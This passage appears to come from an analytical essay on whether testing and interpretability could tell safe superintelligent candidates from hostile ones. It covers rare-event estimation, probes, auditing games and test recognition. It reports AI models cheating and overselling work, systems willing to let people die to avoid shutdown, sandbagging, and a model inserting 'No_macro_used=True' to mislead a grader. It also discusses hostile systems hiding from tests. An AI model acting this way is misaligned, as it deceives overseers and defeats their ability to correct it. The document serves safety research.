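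Belrose and Pope are right that a simple count proves little. But their evidence about generalisation doesn't support a figure as low as 0.1%, because a schemer also performs well on new examples. They also argue that scheming needs long chains of reasoning, which are hard for a network to carry out internally. Newer models can write out their reasoning, so this is less of an obstacle for them.

The evidence from models trained in 2025 and 2026 is mixed. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. In early 2024, he estimated a 20 to 25% chance of catastrophic misalignment from training AIs to achieve results in the world over long periods, and his view of that risk had changed little two years later. The post also reports Ryan Greenblatt's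 list of faults in current models, including overselling incomplete work, playing down problems and cheating on tasks. These show that training doesn't reliably produce what developers want, but a lazy or dishonest assistant is not necessarily hostile. More worrying is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's testimony from December 2025, reported in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, that AI systems had been willing to let people die to avoid being switched off.

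None of this directly measures the base rate for superintelligences. Current models have had little opportunity to take control from people, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what a more capable system would do if it could.

If we treat each estimate of scheming as the share of candidates that are hostile, a developer could meet the 1-in-1,000 target on Belrose and Pope's figure by choosing a candidate at random. On Carlsmith's figure, the check could miss at most about 0.27% of hostile candidates. But his 25% is a degree of belief, and it could mean either that a quarter of training runs produce schemers or that there is a one-in-four chance that nearly all of them do. In the second case, a developer can't rely on finding a safe candidate by training more of them. Both figures also leave out systems that are hostile without scheming.

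### How much risk would be acceptable?

The 1-in-1,000 target is only an illustration, and would be far too high for many other technologies. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* gives the US limit for catastrophic aircraft failures as less than one in a billion per flight-hour. Another version of the list, *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk*, includes these figures:

| Event | Highest tolerated risk |
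|---|---|
| Damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 per year in the US and Japan, 1 in 100,000 in France and Canada |
| Large release of radioactive material | 1 in 100,000 per year in the US and Japan, 1 in 10 million in France |
| Harm to the public from a US space launch | 1 in 10,000 per launch |

All these accidents would leave most people alive, so human extinction seems to call for a lower limit. Russell testified that people would accept as reasonable a risk "closer to 1 in 100 million per year", comparable to the risk from asteroids. Koch reports in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* that Russell wants developers to show, before they release a product, that the risk of losing control is below a fixed threshold. She adds that some chief executives acknowledge a risk closer to 1 in 10, ten million times Russell's figure.

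Engels and colleagues propose that developers estimate the chance of losing control, as the physicist Arthur Compton is said to have estimated the chance that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. The story is a poor source for a threshold. Engels and colleagues call it apocryphal and give Compton's figure as less than 3 in 100,000, while PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* gives it as slightly less than one in three million.

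By contrast, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, finds that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting" if only the interests of people who already exist are counted. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will die without some great advance in medicine. His finding depends heavily on excluding future generations, which extinction would prevent from existing. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, add that people may reasonably accept a higher risk of their own death than of human extinction, because humanity can outlive individuals by having children.

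To turn any of these limits into a miss rate, a developer also needs to know how often a hostile system would cause a catastrophe. If every hostile system did, and the developer made one selection a year from a pool in which half the candidates were safe, the check could miss at most one hostile candidate in about 110 million under Russell's figure. If only one in ten did, the check could miss ten times as many.

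The limit would also affect many people who had no part in choosing it. CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* found that government agencies commonly set acceptable levels of risk for nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or heads of AI companies to make the decision for advanced AI, and suspect that such people are unusually willing to risk extinction.

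## Can test runs reach that accuracy?

Test runs can reach very low miss rates for hostile candidates only if those candidates sometimes misbehave during tests. They can also measure ordinary failures, though the number of runs needed rises quickly as failures get rarer. Researchers have found ways to estimate how often very rare failures occur from far fewer runs, mostly for small models and simple events. None of these methods detects a candidate that behaves well in every test but badly in use.

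### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a share p of its runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that fits reasonably well with a clean record, we set this chance to 5%:

1. (1 − p)^n = 0.05.
2. Taking logarithms, n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

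By what statisticians call the rule of three, a developer who sees 3,000 clean runs can say with 95% confidence that the system fails in at most one run in 1,000, because a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing a clean record. A bound of one in a billion needs three billion clean runs, or about 4.7 billion runs if one of them fails.

A clean record is also only limited evidence that future runs will be clean. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely before testing, then after n clean runs, the chance that the next n will all be clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is about one half when n is large.

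These formulas concern how often one system fails, whereas the miss rate is the share of hostile candidates that pass. If a hostile candidate misbehaves in a fraction q of its tests, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − q)^n. The table shows how many tests would lower the miss rate to 1 in 110 million, the rate a developer needs for a one-in-a-million risk when only 1% of candidates are safe.

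| How often hostile candidates misbehave in tests | Tests needed per candidate |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,840 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 185,000 |
| 1 in a million | 18.5 million |
| Never | No number is enough |

A developer could easily run 1,840 short tests on each candidate. But nobody knows how often a hostile superintelligence would misbehave in a test, and it has good reason never to do so.

### Limits on testing critical software

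Software engineers faced the problem of very rare failures decades ago. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall that some safety-critical systems had to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours of failure-free operation, or about 340,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take about 340 years.

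The requirement had prompted their earlier paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They wrote that requirements for critical software often lie near or beyond the limits of the state of the art, and that developers of the most critical software usually don't rigorously demonstrate that they have met these requirements.

In the same year, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They found that standard statistical methods would require too much testing to be practical, and so would reliability growth models, which use a program's past failures to predict how reliable it will become as programmers fix its faults.

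Another approach is to have several teams write the same program separately, so that the other versions can outvote a faulty one. This depends on the versions failing independently. Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods could not quantify the reliability of these systems either. Testing for independence would mean waiting for the versions to fail together, which should almost never happen if the system is as reliable as its makers hope. A developer who combined several checks on a candidate would have the same difficulty showing that the checks' errors were independent.

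Testing is still useful for less extreme targets. Demonstrating a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, for example, takes only 30,000 trials without a failure. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* calls the levels of reliability that engineers can justify scientifically "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

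Language models are easier to test than aircraft software in that a developer can run many copies quickly. Companies already process billions of queries a day, so three billion short prompts would be expensive but possible. But if each trial were a month-long task, three billion trials would take a total of 250 million years of running time, and each would give a possibly hostile system a month to look for a way to escape.

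### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by making the rare event more common and then correcting for the change. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to some prompt once in 10,000 runs. With 500 ordinary runs, there is a 95% chance of seeing no harmful reply. Suppose also that an altered version of the model gives the same harmful replies once in ten runs. In 500 runs of the altered model, about 50 replies will be harmful. Each was 1,000 times more likely under the altered model than under the original, so it counts as 1/1,000 of a harmful reply. The estimate is therefore 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000.

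If a reply x has probability p(x) under the original model and q(x) under the altered one, each harmful reply from the altered model counts as p(x)/q(x). The average over all samples is correct in the long run if the altered model can produce every harmful reply that the original can.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tried this on five models trained to refuse harmful requests. Like Nazeri and colleagues, they found a direction in a model's internal activity associated with harm. Adding it while the model wrote made harmful replies more likely. A second model judged the replies. For harmful replies with a probability of around 1 in 10,000, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to give similar estimates.

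They also found that testing each prompt only once can be badly misleading. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When it instead generated 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests.

Small changes in wording mattered too. Angell and colleagues estimated that the model Phi-4 had about a 5 in a trillion chance of answering a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. When they reworded the question, without trying to trick the model, the estimate rose to 1.5 in 1,000. The lower figure is uncertain because they had far too few reference samples to confirm it, but the example shows the risk of treating one version of a question as representative.

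Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated much lower probabilities. Their method repeatedly changes the model's weights to make an event more likely, while a penalty discourages the altered model from drifting too far from the original. They tested it on 319 events with GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million weights, and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion. Most events were simple, such as a particular token appearing somewhere in the next 10 to 50 tokens. The rarest had a probability of about one in a billion.

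An estimate this small is hard to check, because ordinary sampling would need about 100 billion runs to measure a one-in-a-billion event with a typical error of 10%. Yang and colleagues avoided this by using the probability the model gave the target token at every step, including the many steps where it produced a different token. Their method works for single tokens but not for most kinds of harmful behaviour.

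For GPT-2 events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method reduced computation by an average factor of more than 800 compared with ordinary sampling, including the computation used to adjust the weights. With 50-token replies, it needed about 1,100 samples to get within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95% of attempts, while ordinary sampling needed about 92 million.

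The savings were much smaller for more complicated events. The largest was a factor of 35 when three target tokens had to appear in order, and a factor of 11 when they could appear in any order. For one fairly common sequence, adjusting the weights took so much computation that the method needed about 59 times more than ordinary sampling.

Importance sampling can also underestimate the risk. Suppose a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster by one route and a one-in-a-million chance by another. If the altered model often takes the first route but almost never the second, the estimate will usually be about 1,000 times too low. Repeating the procedure would not reveal the error, since the samples would be consistent. Yang and colleagues warn that consistent samples can't prove that the altered model has covered every route.

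A developer would also have to run a version of the candidate deliberately made more harmful. This is acceptable with GPT-2. With a superintelligence, the developer would need fewer runs, but each would be more dangerous.

### Searching over inputs

Angell et al. and Yang et al. mostly hold the prompt fixed and study the model's random choices. A hostile candidate might instead misbehave every time it receives a certain rare input. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied a small version of this problem. It used transformers with one, two or four layers that always chose the most probable next token, and estimated how often random inputs would make them choose a particular token.

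The target probabilities ranged from one in a billion to 1 in 100,000. Wu and Hilton first measured them by running the network on about 4.3 billion random inputs, then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs. Two methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that produced the target token. A third, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, split the network's final activations into two parts and combined each first part with every second part. It assumed that the two parts varied independently, which let it turn 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

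All three methods beat ordinary sampling. Importance sampling did best, but it has to find inputs that trigger the event. Wu and Hilton give the example of a network that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, although its probability is easy to estimate by treating the function as random. A hostile network with a cryptographic trigger would defeat the search in the same way.

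Multilevel splitting breaks the search into easier stages. An event with a probability of one in a billion can be the last of nine stages, each of which happens one time in ten if the previous one has happened. A simple version works as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 random samples and score how close each comes to the event.
2. Keep the best 100, and use the lowest score among them as a new minimum.
3. Make ten copies of each and change the copies at random, rejecting any change that takes a copy below the minimum.
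4. Repeat until the samples reach the event, then multiply the shares that survived each stage.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied this method to the same small transformers. Changing one word of an input can alter a network's output abruptly, so they changed the activations near the end of the network instead. The score was the gap between the target token and its strongest competitor.

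Their estimates were less biased than Quadratic Logit Decomposition's, which tended to be too high for the rarest events. But their errors varied more from token to token, and some estimates were far too low. Quadratic Logit Decomposition scored better if underestimates are much worse than overestimates, as they would be when selecting a superintelligence. Importance sampling often found no trigger for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero.

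Splitting also requires a way to measure partial progress toward misbehavior. A network that misbehaves only on an exact password may give no sign that one wrong password is closer to the right one than another. Parulekar and Liu add that their altered activations may not correspond to any real text, and that their estimates are not certified bounds.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

A developer can also try to predict rare failures from slightly less rare ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that each test prompt would produce a harmful answer, even if the model refused in practice. They then tracked how the highest probability rose as they tried more prompts.

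Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 1 in 10^8 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10^4 chance. The exponent has halved, from 8 to 4. If it halves again each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts will have a 1 in 100 chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 will have a 1 in 10 chance. Jones and colleagues fitted this kind of trend to the ten riskiest prompts in each test set.

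The forecasting method was tested on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When it used 900 prompts to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close, and about a third of all forecasts were too low.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 points when no test prompt had made the bad option the more likely choice, which is when a developer needs a forecast. They caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does elsewhere.

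| Study | Models | Rare event | Range tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Transformers with 1 to 4 layers | A particular next token | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000 | Importance sampling did best with 65,536 runs |
| Jones and colleagues | Claude 3 and 3.5 models | Harmful instructions | From 900 prompts to 90,000 | 86% of forecasts within a factor of ten |
| Angell and colleagues | Five models trained to refuse harmful requests | A reply judged harmful | Around 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
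| Parulekar and Liu | Transformers with 1 to 4 layers | A particular next token | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000 | Less bias than an earlier method, but more varied errors |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 | Mostly particular tokens in a reply | Down to 1 in a billion | Over 800 times less computation for rare single tokens |

Extrapolation works only if rare failures follow the same trend as common ones. This is plausible when a model refuses most harmful requests but occasionally complies with one. It is much less plausible for a network with a hidden trigger, whose probability of misbehaving could be practically zero on every prompt but one.

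### When tests differ from deployment

The rule of three assumes that test conditions match deployment conditions, and Jones and colleagues state the same assumption about their forecasts. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this assumption must fail for a superintelligence. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they divide AI development into the period before any AI can kill everyone, when people can test AI and recover from mistakes, and the period after, when one mistake is fatal. Every safe test takes place in the first period, but its result has to hold in the second.

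They compare this to testing whether a colleague called Bob would make a good dictator by putting him in charge of a town. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still remove him, so his good behaviour there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

Researchers could try to trick the AI into thinking that it can take over. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that falls for the trick is less capable than the one that matters, and that being told about a weapon is different from building one and understanding how it works. Researchers could also try to recreate the state of mind that a real opportunity would produce, but they would need a theory of how such minds work, and they couldn't really test that theory until the AI could actually take over.

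Part of this argument concerns the change from a weaker AI to a stronger one. That part matters less if a developer freezes the finished network's weights and tests the same network that will later run. But a superintelligence would also be harder to fool, and the test would still not include the opportunities it would have in real use.

*Returning to ARC* reported that AI systems already recognise evaluations. How often they do so would matter a great deal if their mistakes were random. Suppose a hostile candidate mistakes 1 test in 100 for a real opportunity and acts on it. Then 1,840 independent tests would catch all but about 1 in 110 million such candidates, as in the table above. But if the candidate recognises tests by a clue present in all of them, more tests of the same kind won't help.

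A hostile candidate could also pass tests without recognising them, by behaving well until it sees evidence that no tester could fake, such as the solution to a puzzle that the developer cannot solve. A low measured rate of test recognition would therefore be weak evidence that a candidate is safe. The measured rate could also be too low, because a hostile candidate could hide its suspicion that it is being tested.

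In principle, a test can still reproduce a real opportunity exactly. A frozen network responds only to its input, so it can't distinguish a test from deployment if the inputs are identical. Wu and Hilton suggest sampling test inputs so that every possible deployment input has some chance of appearing, then estimating the probability of a catastrophic response. They add that catastrophe would have to be defined so strictly that a model could not meet the definition by accident.

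Real opportunities might be extremely rare in such a collection. If they made up one input in a trillion, ordinary testing would need about three trillion runs for a 95% chance of including at least one. Importance sampling could reduce this number only if it could find those inputs, which may include the results of months of action in the world. A method that estimated the probability without finding any triggering input would avoid this problem.

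### How much realistic tests and gradual deployment can add

Yudkowsky and Soares are right that good behaviour in tests doesn't prove that a system is safe, but realistic tests can still expose hostile candidates that are careless, impatient or easy to fool. Similarly, if someone took bribes while running a town, that would be a good reason not to give them an army.

How strongly passing the tests indicates that a candidate is safe depends on how many hostile candidates would never misbehave in a test. Suppose half the candidates are hostile, every safe candidate passes, and the developer runs enough tests to catch every hostile candidate that testing can catch.

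| Hostile candidates that never slip | Chance that a candidate that passed is hostile |
|---|---|
| 90% | 47% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% |

More realistic tests can improve these figures by leading more hostile candidates to reveal themselves, but the developer would have to know how well the tests worked. If the developer measured this on models trained to be hostile, the rule of three would apply again, with each model as one trial. To show that the miss rate was below 1 in 1,100, the developer would have to test about 3,300 hostile models and catch every one. Showing that it was below 1 in 110 million would require about 330 million models.

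Gradual deployment adds evidence from real use. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past queries or small trials with users, and continuously measuring the riskiest queries after release. The forecasts would then rely less on artificial prompts, and developers could correct them as evidence arrived. This should work well for failures that become more common as more people use a system, such as harmful answers to unusual questions.

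Testing in stages works less well when each stage gives the system new powers. A million conversations without a failure would support an upper bound of about 3 in a million on the failure rate in similar conversations, but not for a system that had just received control of a company's computers. Expanding access in small steps would help if a hostile system acted too early, while people could still stop it. But a hostile system that could judge its chances accurately would wait until the step at which it could succeed, and its record would show no failures before then.

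## Can interpretability tell safe networks from hostile ones?

Developers can't yet rely on interpretability to tell safe networks from hostile ones. Researchers hope that even a hostile network that controlled everything it did in a test would leave traces of its scheming in its internal computations. In a recent experiment on 56 language models with planted traits, auditors using the best tool missed the trait 42% of the time, and that tool did not look inside the network. If half the candidates were hostile, keeping the risk to 1 in 1,000 would require auditors to miss no more than 1 in 1,100 hostile networks.

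### Linear probes

For each token, every layer of a language model outputs a list of numbers called activations. A developer can record every one of them, so the difficulty is working out what they mean. A linear probe turns them into a score for one property, such as whether the model is lying. To build one, a researcher does the following:

1. Collect activations from cases where the model lies and from cases where it is honest.
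2. Fit a weight for each number in the list, so that the weighted sum is high for lies and low for honest answers.
3. Choose a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm.

A probe takes almost no compute to run, because it needs only one weighted sum per token. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become "a big convert" to probes because they are simple and work.

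However, a probe trained to detect lying may learn some other difference between the honest and dishonest examples. *Rift* (2026) describes probes trained on a small model's true and false answers about one subject, such as geography, and tested on science or history. They separated lies from honest answers perfectly on every subject. But the lies all followed the same template, so the probes may have learned to recognise the template.

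Deception also takes many forms. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares probes aimed at 16 types of deception. Only half the probes were among the three best at detecting the type they were built for. Some types were easy for many of the probes to detect, so those types may partly share a signal. The experiments covered only conversations and question answering, not agents.

*AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe on agents, looking for falsification in records of their work. The probe did very well on a common measure, scoring a deceptive example higher than an honest one about 98% of the time. It did much worse once the researchers set a threshold for flagging deception. When they allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns (steps in the agent's work), the probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs. When they allowed only 1%, it caught 18.9%.

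Those false-alarm rates are per turn. At the 2% setting, an honest agent that took 100 turns would have an 87% chance of setting off at least one alarm if alarms were independent. A developer who rejected every candidate that set off an alarm would reject most of the safe ones.

The records came from Gemini, but the probe read the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the same text. The probe therefore had no access to anything Gemini computed but didn't write down. A probe on the acting model's activations might do better.

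### Sparse autoencoders

A researcher has to decide in advance what a probe should look for, but a sparse autoencoder produces a list of the concepts active in the network without anyone having to choose them.

Reading single neurons doesn't work well for this, because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that this arrangement, called superposition, lets a model express more concepts than it has neurons. To separate these concepts, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to closely reproduce the activations as a sum of a few "features" from a very long list. The researchers, or another AI, then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

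Researchers labeled one feature in an Anthropic model as representing the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations, which is good evidence that the label was right.

Interpretability tools typically err by missing some of a network's concepts. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case those features covered about 3% of them. The autoencoder used to find features may have none for a concept that was rare in its training text, and plans by a network to betray its makers might be rare in ordinary text.

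### Circuit tracing

A list of active features doesn't show how the model uses them. Circuit tracing estimates how strongly each feature influenced later features and the final answer, and produces a diagram of these influences for one response. For example, if someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin".

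*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses such a diagram to explain a strange mistake by Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked the model to solve a simple sum with a code tool, which researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The diagram showed that the model had worked out an answer ending in 91 while reading the question, and that this influenced the reply more than the tool's result did.

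A diagram like this may explain one reply correctly but be unreliable for the next. It also leaves out any features missing from the list. In 2025, Amodei wrote that researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and that he expected a model to contain millions.

### Models that describe activations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a tool that describes activations in ordinary English. It uses two modified copies of the model under study, a verbaliser and a reconstructor, and trains them together:

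1. The verbaliser receives an activation list and writes a short explanation.
2. The reconstructor reads only the explanation and tries to reproduce the list.
3. Training rewards both copies when the reproduction is close to the original.

After training, the reproductions accounted for 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

In one example, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The explanation of the model's activations at the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the explanation to fit "mouse" instead, then used the reconstructor to alter the activations to match. About half the time, the model then changed its rhyme, usually to "mouse" or "house". So the explanation had captured, though imperfectly, something the model was using.

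The tool's characteristic error is to invent details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Its claims about the general theme were more accurate than its claims about details, and true claims were more likely than false ones to recur across neighbouring tokens. A reader can catch an invented quotation by checking the passage, but has no such way to check a claim that the model was planning to deceive someone.

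The verbaliser also starts as a copy of the network it describes, so if a candidate were hostile, a modified copy of it would write the explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the explanations may still be honest, because training rewards the verbaliser for conveying what the activations contain. The two copies could in principle develop a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the explanations probably conveyed information through their ordinary meaning.

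Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also notes that the tool is impractical for covering a long transcript completely, because it writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present early work on an improved version of the Jacobian lens, a simpler tool that reads out concepts from a layer with a single linear calculation.

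### Searching for planted traits

To measure how well these tools work, researchers plant a trait in a model and ask auditors who don't know what it is to find it. In 2025, Anthropic ran such a test with a model that secretly sought high scores from its reward model, the program that scores answers during training. The model was trained on fictional research describing 52 supposed biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of them and hide this.

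*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of four teams found the hidden objective. But Anthropic later explained that the interpretability tools had worked by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour to the training data. This method would be less useful against a hostile trait that no particular set of documents had caused.

In 2026, Anthropic repeated the game with an AI auditor that could not search the training data. The auditor identified the hidden motive in 12 to 15% of attempts with the activation describer, and in less than 3% with only other tools. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but revealed none for exploiting the reward model. Descriptions from a describer trained on a later layer included individual biases but not the motive behind them.

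In a broader test, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 traits in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. The traits included flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and cheating on impossible coding problems. They planted each trait using either example conversations or fictional documents about the model, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. This produced 56 models.

The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58%. This tool had a helper model write many different opening passages, which the investigated model continued as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant.

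Interpretability tools helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confessing. In one case, a sparse autoencoder found features for competitive programming, a good clue that the model cheated on coding problems, but the auditor asked generic questions and missed the cheating. Another tool, which altered activations to make models more honest, made them confess to faults they didn't have, and the success rate with it was only 22%.

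The table compares these results with the highest miss rates that would keep a developer's risk to 1 in 1,000, given a 10% false-alarm rate.

| Experiment or target | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Probe for falsification, with alarms on 2% of neutral turns | 43% |
| The same probe, with alarms on 1% of neutral turns | 81% |
| Audit of 56 models, with the best tool | 42% |
| The same audit, average over all tools on the hardest group of models | 78% |
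| Search for the hidden motive, with the activation describer | 85–88% |
| Affordable if 99% of candidates are safe | 8.9% |
| Affordable if half are safe | 0.09% |
| Affordable if 1% are safe | 0.0009% |

If half the candidates were hostile and a check missed 42% of the hostile ones but never rejected a safe one, about 30% of the systems that passed would be hostile. To meet the 1-in-1,000 target, the check would have to miss only about 0.1% of hostile candidates, or about 1/420 as many.

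The comparison is somewhat unfair to the auditors because they had to name the trait, whereas a developer only has to notice that something is wrong and reject the candidate. A stronger auditor than Haiku 4.5 would probably also do better. But all 56 models had a hidden trait, and the auditors knew this, so the experiment can't show how often an auditor would flag a safe model.

Running the same audit many times would also help less than the average success rate suggests, because it would mostly find the same easy traits. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained with fictional documents, but gave almost no advantage on models trained with conversations and the stronger resistance to confessing.

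### How companies use the tools before release

Interpretability's clearest practical benefit so far has been to improve tests of behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Nanda and seven colleagues, describes an example from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had fallen to 0% because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with recognising a test, the rate rose to about 8%, so the original results had made the model look much safer than it was.

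During the 2026 audit of Opus 4.6, researchers used the describer to look for suspicions that the model did not express. They read its explanations at 50 random points in each transcript. In a test of whether the model would do things like delete important files, 16% of transcripts showed signs that the model recognised it was being tested, though it never said so. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, and less than 1% in ordinary conversations.

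These percentages are useful for comparing tests but don't measure how strongly the model believed it was being tested. In a simulation where the model could blackmail an engineer, the describer's output showed fewer signs of suspicion than the model's written reasoning. Sampling fifty points in a reply of several thousand tokens could easily miss the relevant passage.

Anthropic also used the describer in its audit of Claude Mythos Preview. In one training task, the model had to avoid macros (a kind of programming shortcut), but it used one and added the line "No_macro_used=True". The explanations described this line as a way to mislead the grader, although the model had not written that it intended to mislead anyone.

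OpenAI uses interpretability for continuous monitoring. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of its internal system, followed by an AI reviewer and more thorough investigations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits. In all these uses, interpretability is one source of evidence about particular faults, and nobody has turned it into a pass-or-fail test for hostility.

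### Why success on planted traits may not carry over

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted traits may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. Across all tools, their auditors succeeded 51% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22% on the hardest. The two groups had the same 14 traits but were trained differently. Hostility that arose during ordinary training could be even harder to find if it were spread through the whole network. It could also be easier, because a goal that shaped everything a system did might leave more traces than a tendency to flatter.

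Most of the planted traits are also much milder than hostility. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that its audits could catch a model trained to sabotage the company, but the sabotage was overt. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) is about a more relevant skill, deliberately doing badly on tests. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, auditors in that game who could only talk to the models could not identify the ones underperforming on purpose.

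A developer would also need to know how often the tool misses hostile superintelligences, and nobody has a confirmed example of one. Even a perfect score on the 56 models would only be evidence that the miss rate on similar models is below about 5%. If we count each of the 14 traits as one trial, because its four versions have so much in common, the limit rises to about 19%.

Interpretability tools also leave part of the network unexplained. Nanda (2025) argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that finding evidence of deception is much easier than proving its absence: "How do you know you didn't just miss it?" He asks whether understanding 90%, 99%, or 99.99% of a model would be enough.

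One reader suggested running only the part of a network that researchers understood. If they could explain 99.9% of it, they could build a system from the explanation and leave out the 0.1% that might contain deception, without anyone having to recognise it. Another participant answered that the explanation itself might carry hidden information, for example in the exact strength of each feature, and that many individually sensible parts might combine in an unexpected way. The suggestion also needs far more complete explanations than researchers have produced. A third participant said that existing ones covered no more than 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts of networks they were meant to explain.

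Networks may be more readable than assumed in this exchange. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises an essay in which Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that superposition is much less common than researchers thought. When he audited the model Qwen3-32B, roughly nine in ten neurons appeared to do mainly one job, and only 2 to 4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. If this holds for larger models, researchers could often study neurons directly. However, Africa calls it a working hypothesis, and knowing what each neuron responds to would still not reveal what the neurons do together.

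Finally, a more capable system may use different concepts. A probe trained on a weaker model's lies might miss a stronger model's deception if it takes forms nobody has labelled. A superintelligence might also use concepts that no human language has a word for, which a describer could only approximate in familiar words. Retraining the tools for each new model would require new examples of hostility from that model, which researchers lack.

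### How reliable interpretability could become

Amodei was optimistic about interpretability in 2025. He thought behaviour was poor evidence about deception, so he wanted researchers to develop a "brain scan" that would reveal tendencies to lie or seek power. Anthropic's goal was to reach the point by 2027 where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". Amodei said he would "bet strongly" on a sophisticated and reliable scan within five to ten years, but he feared that very powerful AI would arrive first.

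The audits published in 2026 fall well short of that goal. Even detecting most problems would not be enough to select a superintelligence from a pool with many hostile candidates. If half the pool were hostile, and a scan caught 99% of the hostile systems and wrongly rejected 10% of the safe ones, about 1.1% of the systems that passed would be hostile.

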